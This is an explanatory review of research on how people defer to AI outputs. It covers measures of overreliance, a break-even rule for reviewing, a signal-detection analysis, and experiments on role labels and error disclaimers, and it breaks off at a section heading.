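# How task framing and instructions affect human deference to AI outputs

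## What deference to AI output is and how it is measured

Deference to AI output means adopting an output because an AI system produced it, with little or no checking. It matters wherever an organisation has a person assess AI output before a decision is made, such as an analyst who checks figures a language model extracted from annual reports, or a radiologist who reads a scan alongside an automated suggestion. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for such oversight, includes spotting a faulty output and deciding whether to override it among the overseer's tasks.

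A person reviewing an AI output can accept, reject or change it. Whoever sets up the review decides how to describe the AI, what to say about its errors and which steps to require. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether, and how much, those choices affect reviewers' deference.

### Automation bias and the two ways to be wrong

Before language models existed, aviation researchers described this habit among people working with automated aids. They called it automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, add that people do this even when better information that contradicts the machine is available. They distinguish two resulting errors. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation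 without checking it, as when an analyst copies a wrong revenue figure into a spreadsheet. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an analyst overlooks a restated figure that the AI did not flag.

Several terms are related to this one. Researchers disagree on whether automation complacency, meaning reduced attention to a machine that usually works, is separate from it, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid a system's advice even when it is good. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops constructing an answer and adopts the AI's as their own. They contrast it with offloading, in which the person deliberately delegates one defined step, such as giving a sum to a calculator.

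Trust differs from deference because it is an attitude, while deference is a behavior. A reviewer may distrust a system and still follow it because they have no alternative. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue against using trust questionnaires to measure reliance.

Deferring is not a mistake in itself. If an AI is usually right and the reviewer knows little about the subject, following it is sensible, and the price only appears when the output is wrong. So the accounting has to keep right and wrong outputs apart:

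| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| **Reviewer rejects or changes it** | False rejection | Caught error |

Papers also call a miss "overreliance" or "undercorrection", and a false rejection "underreliance". Some call every false rejection an "overcorrection", though the word is more useful for a rise in false rejections that does more harm than the misses it prevents would have done.

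The table records outcomes but not the reasons for them. It puts a reviewer who accepts a wrong figure after studying it for ten minutes in the same cell as one who accepts it without looking. Deference to a right output goes unnoticed because it counts as a correct acceptance. Determining whether the AI's answer changed what a person did requires an experiment.

### The usual experiment

In most of these experiments, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then may revise their own. Researchers call this a judge-advisor design, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. The experimenter knows the correct answers and often decides when the AI will be wrong. Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI instead of running one.

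The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. In half of them, the participant and the AI agreed from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from those cases. Someone who answers "benign", sees the AI answer "benign" and stays with "benign" may have relied on the AI completely or ignored it. The informative cases are the disagreements in which one side is right.

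| First answer | AI advice | Participant keeps the first answer | Participant switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which people correctly keep their own answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which they correctly switch to the AI's. Some studies report only how often people's final answers agree with the AI (the agreement fraction) or how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's (the switch fraction). These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't show whether people accepted the right outputs. Suppose 180 of 200 outputs are right. A perfect reviewer accepts only those 180. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random also accepts 180, but about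 18 of them are wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. The AI disagreed with people's own judgment in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. They seem stubborn rather than deferential, perhaps partly because they had already committed to an answer and wanted to defend it. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore understate deference in workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. These experiments also draw mostly on lay people and crowd workers, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review.

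### What a wrong recommendation costs

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

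Three physicians blinded to group assignment scored the reasoning. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained an error, so the 14-point difference is an average over good and bad advice. If scores on the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was closer to 28 points.

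(The same researchers later tried a nudge against the bias on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

Two features of the trial limit what the 14-point gap shows. The researchers planted the errors, so the gap measures the harm done when the AI gives a wrong recommendation, not how often it gives one. And the comparison group received good AI advice rather than working without AI. That advice may have raised the group's performance above what its members could do alone, in which case part of the gap is help that the other group never received.

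Shaw and Nave's first experiment can separate the benefit of correct AI answers from the harm of wrong ones, because some participants had no AI. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Those with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A study without the no-AI group would have found a 40-point gap and might have attributed all of it to deference, even though 25 of those points were the benefit of correct answers.

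Even when people do worse with AI than without it, they may be reasonably following a tool that usually works. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed their experiments to rule out this explanation by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. A later experiment also measured confidence, and some of its participants earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. Among those with no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Participants could not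 have known that this AI was nearly always wrong, so their choice to consult it could still be reasonable. But the design shows that the drop in "I don't know" answers was not caused by good advice.

Expertise reduces deference to wrong AI output but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

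### When reviewing beats accepting everything

An organisation might respond to results like these by telling reviewers to be tougher, but whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right.

Let p be the share of outputs that are right, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Accepting everything leaves an error in 1 − p of the outputs. Reviewing leaves the misses, (1 − p)(1 − h), plus the false rejections, p × f. Reviewing wins if

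(1 − p)(1 − h) + p × f < 1 − p

Subtracting the misses from both sides leaves p × f < (1 − p) × h. In words, the reviewer must remove more errors than they add. Rearranged, this is the break-even rule:

h / f > p / (1 − p)

At p = 50%, the right-hand side is 1, so a reviewer improves the results as long as they catch wrong outputs at a higher rate than they reject right ones. The right-hand side rises to 9 at p = 90% and 99 at p = 99%, so a reviewer has to be more selective to improve the results of a more accurate AI.

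In an invented case, an AI system extracts 200 figures from company reports and gets 20 wrong, so p is 90% and the bar is 9. Reviewer A catches 70% of the wrong figures and falsely rejects 5% of the right ones. That leaves 6 misses and 9 false rejections, or 15 errors instead of 20. When A's manager asks for a stricter review, A catches 80% of the wrong figures but falsely rejects 10% of the right ones.

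| | Accept everything | A's usual review | A's stricter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures missed (of 20) | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Right figures rejected (of 180) | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Errors left | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| h / f (must exceed 9) | – | 14 | 8 |

The stricter review catches more errors than A's usual review but leaves the file with more errors than no review would. It prevented 2 misses but added 9 false rejections, because right figures outnumber wrong ones nine to one and a small rise in suspicion mostly leads A to reject right ones. A's usual review would also become worse than no review if the AI improved enough. If only 2 of the 200 figures were wrong and A kept the same error rates, A would leave between 10 and 11 errors, while accepting everything would leave 2.

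The rule rests on three assumptions, and real reviews often break them. It assumes that the reviewer fixes every error they catch. If A replaces a wrong figure with another wrong figure, the catch is worth nothing. It also assumes that a false rejection ends as an error. A reviewer who returns to the source document before changing anything will restore some of the right figures, and if A restored half of them, the stricter review would leave 4 + 9 = 13 errors and beat accepting everything comfortably. Lastly, it gives a miss and a false rejection the same cost. Where a miss is k times as costly, the bar drops to p / (1 − p) divided by k. In the example the stricter review overtakes A's usual one once a miss costs more than four and a half times as much as a false rejection, which is easy to imagine for a drug dose and harder for a figure in an internal slide. (The reviewer's time is a further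 cost, and the rule leaves it out.)

Berger and colleagues' tasks had two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's answer always led to an error if the AI was right and a correct answer if it was wrong. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. To make fewer errors in these disputed cases than if they always took the AI's answer, people had to resist wrong advice more than 1.6 (21/13) times as often as right advice. They resisted wrong advice 80% of the time and right advice 66% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. On these averages, they made 16 or 17 errors in the disputed cases, compared with 13 if they had always taken the AI's answer. In some of the ten datasets, however, people with advice did better than the AI alone.

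### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a faint signal from noise, can show in which respect Reviewer A's two sets of results differ and in which they are nearly the same. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to human oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each output raises some doubt in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, measured by how far apart the two ranges lie. The threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting an output.

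Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to people checking AI-assisted work. One converts h and f into positions on a bell curve, written z(h) and z(f), and computes

sensitivity d′ = z(h) − z(f)

threshold c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

For A's usual review, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.17 and c is 0.56. For the stricter review, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Sensitivity has barely moved. The threshold has fallen by more than half: A now rejects a figure on much less doubt. The manager's instruction made A more suspicious and no better at seeing which figures deserved suspicion. (With few wrong outputs a reviewer may catch all of them or none, which makes d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, adding half a case to the count of catches and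 one to the total, with the same for false rejections.)

The theory also gives the best threshold for a given reviewer. In Peh and colleagues' version, the reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = [p / (1 − p)] × [(value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false rejection) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

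If both brackets in the second fraction are equal, β is p / (1 − p), the same 9 as before, which means rejecting a figure once it is more likely wrong than right. The break-even rule applies to the review as a whole, while β applies to the next rejection. With a sensitivity of 2.17, A would do best by catching only about 53% of the wrong figures and rejecting about 2% of the right ones, which leaves between 12 and 13 errors. A's usual review passed the break-even test but was already too strict, so the manager asked for a change in the wrong direction.

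The distinction between threshold and sensitivity matters for designing instructions because the two problems need different fixes. Telling reviewers how suspicious to be may correct a threshold that is too high or too low. Poor sensitivity needs something that helps the reviewer see the error, such as better evidence or more skill. Berger and colleagues found a case for less suspicion in a dataset where people had to pick out fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. According to their model, people would have gained a good deal from following the AI more often, without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad.

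Peh and colleagues warn that scoring reviewers only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, since someone who rejects everything gets full marks. They propose including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and penalizing reviewers who change them.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in people's threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (the ability to tell when the theme was present) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their threshold shifted by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation.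 Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold.

Benk and Miller's threshold is for accepting a theme, not for rejecting an AI output. The papers also define a "hit" differently. It is a correctly found theme for Benk and Miller, following correct advice for Berger and colleagues, and correcting an error for Peh and colleagues. A high hit rate can therefore mean that reviewers trusted the AI in one paper and doubted it in another.

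## Describing the AI's role to the people who use it

Before reviewers see an AI system's output, whoever set up the review has usually called the system a tool, an expert, a teammate or a critic. Renaming the system takes almost no effort. But many studies of AI "roles" change other things along with the name, so it is hard to establish whether the name itself affects how much of the output people accept.

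The system in the earlier example extracts figures from company reports. Its owner could rename it "AI analyst" and change nothing else. The owner could also reprogram it to argue against figures that a person enters, or tell staff to justify any figure they change. These are three different interventions, though people might describe each of them as giving the AI a new role.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
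|---|---|---|
| The label | "AI tool" becomes "AI employee" | The output and the reviewer's powers |
| What the AI shows | The system argues against the reviewer's answer instead of giving its own | The reviewer's powers |
| Who holds authority | Reviewers must justify departing from the AI's answer | Often the name and the output |

The word "team" is an especially unreliable guide to how people worked with the AI. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human–AI teaming and related collaboration in full. Of the 27 that studied one person working with an AI, 14 used team or collaboration terms, as did 20 of the 23 that studied several people working as peers. A finding about "AI teammates" may therefore concern one person reading an AI's suggestion alone. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output.

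### Tool, machine, companion and expert

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied only how they described language models, using three short videos that presented them as machines, tools or companions. In their second experiment, 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Their answers agreed with Theta's 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences were not statistically significant.

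The companion video led viewers to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, but they did not follow Theta more often. The tool video may have had little effect because it matched what people already thought. In the cooperation game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players with a teammate labelled as AI still saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

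The machine video's one effect was to widen the gap between how often people followed Theta's consistent answers and its contradictory ones. Half of the answers contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Across all groups, people followed 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Viewers of the machine video followed 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine helps people stay vigilant. But the researchers had made the contradictory answers right as often as the consistent ones, so the extra doubt didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It would help where contradictory answers are more likely to be wrong.

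Calling an AI an expert could make people accept its advice more often because they rely on the credential instead of evidence, but there is little evidence that it does. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants read a favourable description of an AI that sometimes declined to answer. Before seeing it decline, the participants in this group who were rated as experts accepted its advice 3.9 percentage points more often than experts in the control group (p = 0.78). That p value implies a standard error of about 14 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a large one.

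*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared advice written in different styles, with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Neither kind of label significantly changed the gap between expert-style and AI-style advice in how far people intended to rely on it. (Intentions are also weaker evidence than decisions.)

### Teammates and AI employees

Some companies now put AI agents on their organisational charts, with names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked in such a company. They then gave managers five documents with built-in errors and told each of three groups that the author was either an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. According to the magazine SUCCESS, managers had 20 minutes, the AI employee was called "Alex-3"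 and the human "Alex", and the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable. All three groups received identical documents, so this study too tested only the effect of the label.

Across the full sample, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. But managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart caught 7 percentage points fewer errors when they believed that an AI employee, rather than an AI tool, had written the documents (roughly 37% instead of 44%, a relative fall of 16%). With the employee label, they also asked for additional review 22 percentage points more often.

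This result is preliminary and comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 worked in such companies, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each label. Companies with AI on the chart also tend to be larger, and more of their managers use generative AI every week, so something other than the chart may explain why the label had an effect there. Wiles and colleagues' own explanation is that the label "AI employee" lacks credibility in companies where no AI has a formal position.

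Managers checked work most carefully when they thought a human had done it, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They checked an AI employee's work less carefully than a tool's, although the word "employee" might have been expected to make them more careful, since colleagues make mistakes. In the subgroup, managers also held themselves less responsible for the work and the AI more responsible. In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but they may start to blame the spreadsheet if they call it Steve.

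*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. When interviewees treated a language model as a tool, a person clearly owned the decision, and errors counted as limitations of the tool or as misuse. When they treated it as a teammate, ownership became unclear. One user-experience researcher said, "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Some teams delayed or abandoned systems that worked well technically because they could not settle who owned the outcome.

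The same interviewees liked having an AI teammate for brainstorming, where ideas are provisional and a person makes the final decision. However, they were deciding how to build systems, not checking output. Their accounts suggest why calling an AI a teammate could weaken review, but cannot show how many errors reviewers would miss as a result.

### An AI with values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a description of the AI meant to reduce reliance on it. They recruited 149 people online, 76 in the United States and 73 in India, and asked each to write two short texts, such as one about a favourite food or a request to a boss for leave. As people typed, the language model GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

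The description was a bar chart of the AI's supposed values. To make it, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to GPT-4o at least ten times each. The chart showed, for example, how the model ranked family, work and religion. Four groups did different things before writing:

| Group | Before writing | People | Share of final text from the AI |
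|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Answered the values questions | 40 | 36.4% |
| AI values | Saw the chart | 39 | 23.8% |
| Primed | Answered the questions, then saw the chart | 34 | Not significantly below baseline |
| Comparison | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers beside their own | 36 | Not significantly below baseline |

Reliance, measured as the share of characters in the final text that came from AI suggestions, was 35% lower in the group that only saw the chart than in the baseline group. (The 20% reduction in the paper's abstract is an average over all three groups that saw a chart.) That group's texts also resembled one another less. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison with people's own values to work best, and they speculate that it instead made the AI seem more like a person. Most of the AI's suggestions had no bearing on the values in the chart, so the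 chart seems to have changed how people wrote even though it gave them little information about the suggestions.

The size of this effect is uncertain, and so is its cause. The baseline group answered questions about their own values before writing, while the chart-only group answered them afterwards, so the two groups differed in more than the chart. The primed group is a cleaner comparison because its members did what the baseline group did and then saw the chart. Their reliance was not significantly lower than the baseline group's. The significance test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, because it has 156 degrees of freedom, which fits 158 texts but not 79 people. A correlation of about 0.4 between a person's two texts would be enough for the result to miss the study's significance threshold.

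The experiment also did not distinguish correct output from incorrect output. A suggestion about someone's favourite food can't be wrong in the way a revenue figure can. The chart may have helped people write in their own words, as intended, but we don't know whether it would help anyone catch an error.

### Critics and devil's advocates

Calling an AI a critic usually changes its output as well as its label, because the system has to produce criticism. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The researchers used the judge-advisor design but varied the form of the AI's help. They tested two AIs, one right on 90% of the items and the other on 65%, and told participants which accuracy to expect. People working alone got about 80% right.

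| Role | What participants saw | Result compared with other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The AI's answer, with words in the text that counted for and against it | Fewest false rejections with the 90% AI, most misses with the 65% AI |
| Analyzer | Evidence for and against every category, with two likely ones highlighted but no recommendation | Highest final accuracy with the 65% AI |
| Devil's advocate | Evidence against the participant's own answer and an alternative to consider, even if the AI agreed with the participant | Fewer misses but more false rejections |

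With the 90% AI, people were most accurate when it recommended an answer, probably because it was better at the task than they were and a recommendation passes on its right answers most directly. The 65% AI was worse than people working alone, and when the two disagreed, the person was more often right. Presenting evidence without an answer to copy, as the analyzer did, therefore helped, but the analyzer's lead was significant only over the devil's advocate, not over the recommender.

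The devil's advocate result fits the trade-off between misses and false rejections. An AI that objects to every answer also objects to correct ones, so it leads people to abandon some answers they should have kept. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the AI, whichever one they had.

The counts of misses need some care. The 90% AI was wrong on only 2 of the 20 items, so its figures depend on how people handled two news stories. Ma and colleagues also counted a miss whenever the AI's prediction and the person's final answer were both wrong. People working with the analyzer or the devil's advocate never directly saw the prediction, so some of their misses may have been their own mistakes.

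Other researchers have given the critic a personality and hidden that it was an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-person groups for ten-minute text discussions. Some groups included one or two AI members that were either supportive or contrarian. Participants identified an AI member as AI only 31% of the time, so any effect came mainly from its behaviour, not an "AI" label.

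In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered the quality of discussion and people's sense that it was safe to speak up, while a supportive AI raised the quality of discussion. On most tasks, neither persona changed how much individuals improved. The exception was a task with an expert solution, ranking items for survival in the cold. People who had talked with one contrarian AI improved more on this task than those in all-human groups. People paired with two supportive AIs also improved more, so disagreement alone can't explain the improvement.

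Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, used the same method with 224 students inventing a film plot. In 38% of groups with a contrarian AI, the discussion at some point moved from an idea to a challenge to a combination of ideas, compared with 13% of all-human groups. But the AI made most of the challenges. Students in the contrarian-AI groups were less satisfied and felt less safe, and their later writing was no more creative.

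A contrarian AI can therefore fill a discussion with criticism while the people in it criticise little themselves, which differs from asking reviewers to look for flaws. None of these experiments tested the word "critic" on its own.

### When the AI's answer becomes the default

An AI can take on a manager's authority without being called a manager. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked with AI systems and distinguished three roles by who made the decision.

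In healthcare, the AI was an assistant. Doctors considered its suggestions and made the final decision, and overriding it was a normal part of their job. In banking, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain refusals they had not made and often did not understand. They had few ways to correct a decision, so it makes little sense to measure how often they deferred. In the third group, which included restaurant-chain crew and a recruiting director, the AI acted as a manager. People were expected to follow its output and had to explain why if they didn't. The recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

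That rule makes every rejection more burdensome for the reviewer, including the correct ones. In the formula for the best threshold, β is 9, as before, when the AI is right 90% of the time and all four values and costs equal 1. Suppose having to explain a rejection lowers its payoff to the reviewer by half a unit. The cost of a false rejection rises to 1.5 and the value of a catch falls to 0.5, so β rises to 9 × 2.5/1.5 = 15. For the reviewer, rejecting an output is now worthwhile only if it is at least 63% likely to be wrong, up from 50%, even though the AI and the reviewer's skill haven't changed.

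Workers did not always obey an AI that had authority. One crew member said that staff followed the AI's schedule for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. Each role in this study came from a different line of work, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast was due to the AI's position and how much to the jobs. The interviews show how a default can discourage people from rejecting output, but not how often it does.

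### Two descriptions of one system

The following descriptions could both introduce the system that extracts figures from company reports. This one is likely to raise deference:

> Iris is our new AI analyst. She is an expert in company accounts and prepares final figures for your approval. If you change one of Iris's figures, record your reason in the log.

This one is likely to lower it:

> This software uses a language model to copy figures from company reports into a draft table. You decide which figures go into the file. You can change any figure without giving a reason.

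No experiment has compared these two texts, and some parts have better support than others. The last sentence of each may matter most, because it changes what a reviewer has to do. The name and job title are more likely to matter in a company that already treats AI agents as staff. The word "expert" is included because it plausibly raises acceptance, though experiments have not shown that it does.

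Some direct evidence supports using the word "draft". The software company Atlassian asked 903 knowledge workers to evaluate a proposal with two fundamental flaws. They were less likely to spot the flaws when AI had polished the text, and an "Early Draft" label almost removed this effect. Measuring whether people spot two planted flaws doesn't show whether the label also led them to criticise sound parts.

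The second description is not necessarily better. If it made Reviewer A as suspicious as the manager's request for a stricter review did, the file would have 22 errors instead of 15.

Reviewers' behaviour can show that a label is misleading them. They may mark fewer errors themselves while passing more work to colleagues for a second look, as managers in one subgroup of Wiles and colleagues' study did. How they talk about mistakes can be another sign. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong with an AI agent called Kevin, people at the company ask why Kevin made a mistake. If nobody asks who approved the work, the name may have led people to overlook the reviewer's role.

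Another useful check is whether reviewers accept self-contradictory output as readily as consistent output. Chen and colleagues' participants noticed such contradictions whichever video they had watched, so a reviewer who accepts them is probably not reading closely. If people change the AI's output less often when a supervisor is watching, they may be following the rule about departing from it rather than their own judgment. A label can also lead reviewers to defer too little, which shows when they change figures that already match the source document.

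## Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Neither of those descriptions mentioned that the extraction system gets some figures wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT always display a notice that they can make mistakes, and the system's owner could add a similar one. The owner could also give reviewers more specific information.

| What reviewers get | Example for the extraction system | What it could change |
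|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | How suspicious they are of everything |
| Accuracy figure | "90% of figures are right" | The same, but with a number to aim for |
| Failure description | "Most errors are in restated figures" | Where they look |
| Practice with failures | A training file in which the system gets figures wrong | Whether they look at all |
| Signal on each case | A mark beside a figure that a second program read differently | Which outputs they doubt |

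A notice that the AI may make mistakes applies equally to every output, so a reviewer who takes it seriously has reason to doubt all outputs a little more, but not to doubt any one more than another. The notice should therefore lower the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output without changing their sensitivity to errors. To become more sensitive, reviewers need information that differs between outputs or a stronger habit of checking the evidence.

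### Standing disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. One group saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. That group changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the group without a warning.

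The paper's title is more definite than its result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so with a starting rate of 15.3%, the warning could have cut changes to about 8% or raised them to about 32%. The students also deferred little to ChatGPT, which left little room for a warning to reduce deference. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it, they scored 0.15, half the average in earlier advice experiments, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already close to its minimum. Because the researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, the students had no clear error to catch.

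A disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated by eye how many objects were in two photographs of jars. The experiment used the judge-advisor design, with advice generated by GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. For one group, the advice always ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and gave the reason that the AI might not know the whole context.

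On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised the share of wrong advice that people resisted from 44% to 56%. The share of right advice they rejected fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. These rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.26 to 0.70, while the threshold (c) hardly moved, from 0.28 to 0.20. A vague notice should do the opposite, moving the threshold and leaving sensitivity about the same. One possible reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so people who were reminded to verify the advice could do so.

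The disclaimer brought no such gain when people estimated the number of chickpeas in a photograph, which nobody can verify. It made people less likely to adopt the AI's number outright when that number was no better than their own (21%, down from 32%). They also seemed less likely to adopt it when it was better, though this difference was not significant (39%, down from 47%).

The logic result is also fragile. It rests on two questions, and the disclaimer group's final answers were not significantly more accurate. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with the control group, once on the logic task and under three definitions of reliance on the estimation task. Of these twelve tests of their main ratio, only this one reached significance (p = 0.04), which could easily be luck.

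Participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, but an analyst might see it four hundred times in a month. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing it, as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false. They think disclaimers suit new or occasional users best.

Many people already know that AI makes mistakes before a disclaimer tells them. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" got only 1.5. Some respondents wanted to know how to check quickly, or which kinds of answer were more reliable. The researchers,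 who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend giving concrete advice on checking instead of repeating vague warnings.

But the wording people like may not make them check the AI's output. The same respondents liked phrases about AI "constantly improving", which could just as easily reassure them.

A disclaimer might even raise trust. Some of the 52 respondents in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The study is small and relies on self-ratings, which look unreliable here because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold.

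The problem may be worse when the AI speaks for an organisation, as a customer-service chatbot or a staff knowledge tool does. People usually use such a system to get something done, such as changing a booking, not to assess its accuracy. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence and found that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but also among the least effective. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which studies often treat as the same. In one experiment they describe, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

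Much of their evidence comes from related settings, because field studies of these advisors are rare. They also point out that the organisation posting the disclaimer usually also advertises the system, and the advertising may undo the warning.

An organisation also can't count on a notice to protect it legally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

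### An overall accuracy figure

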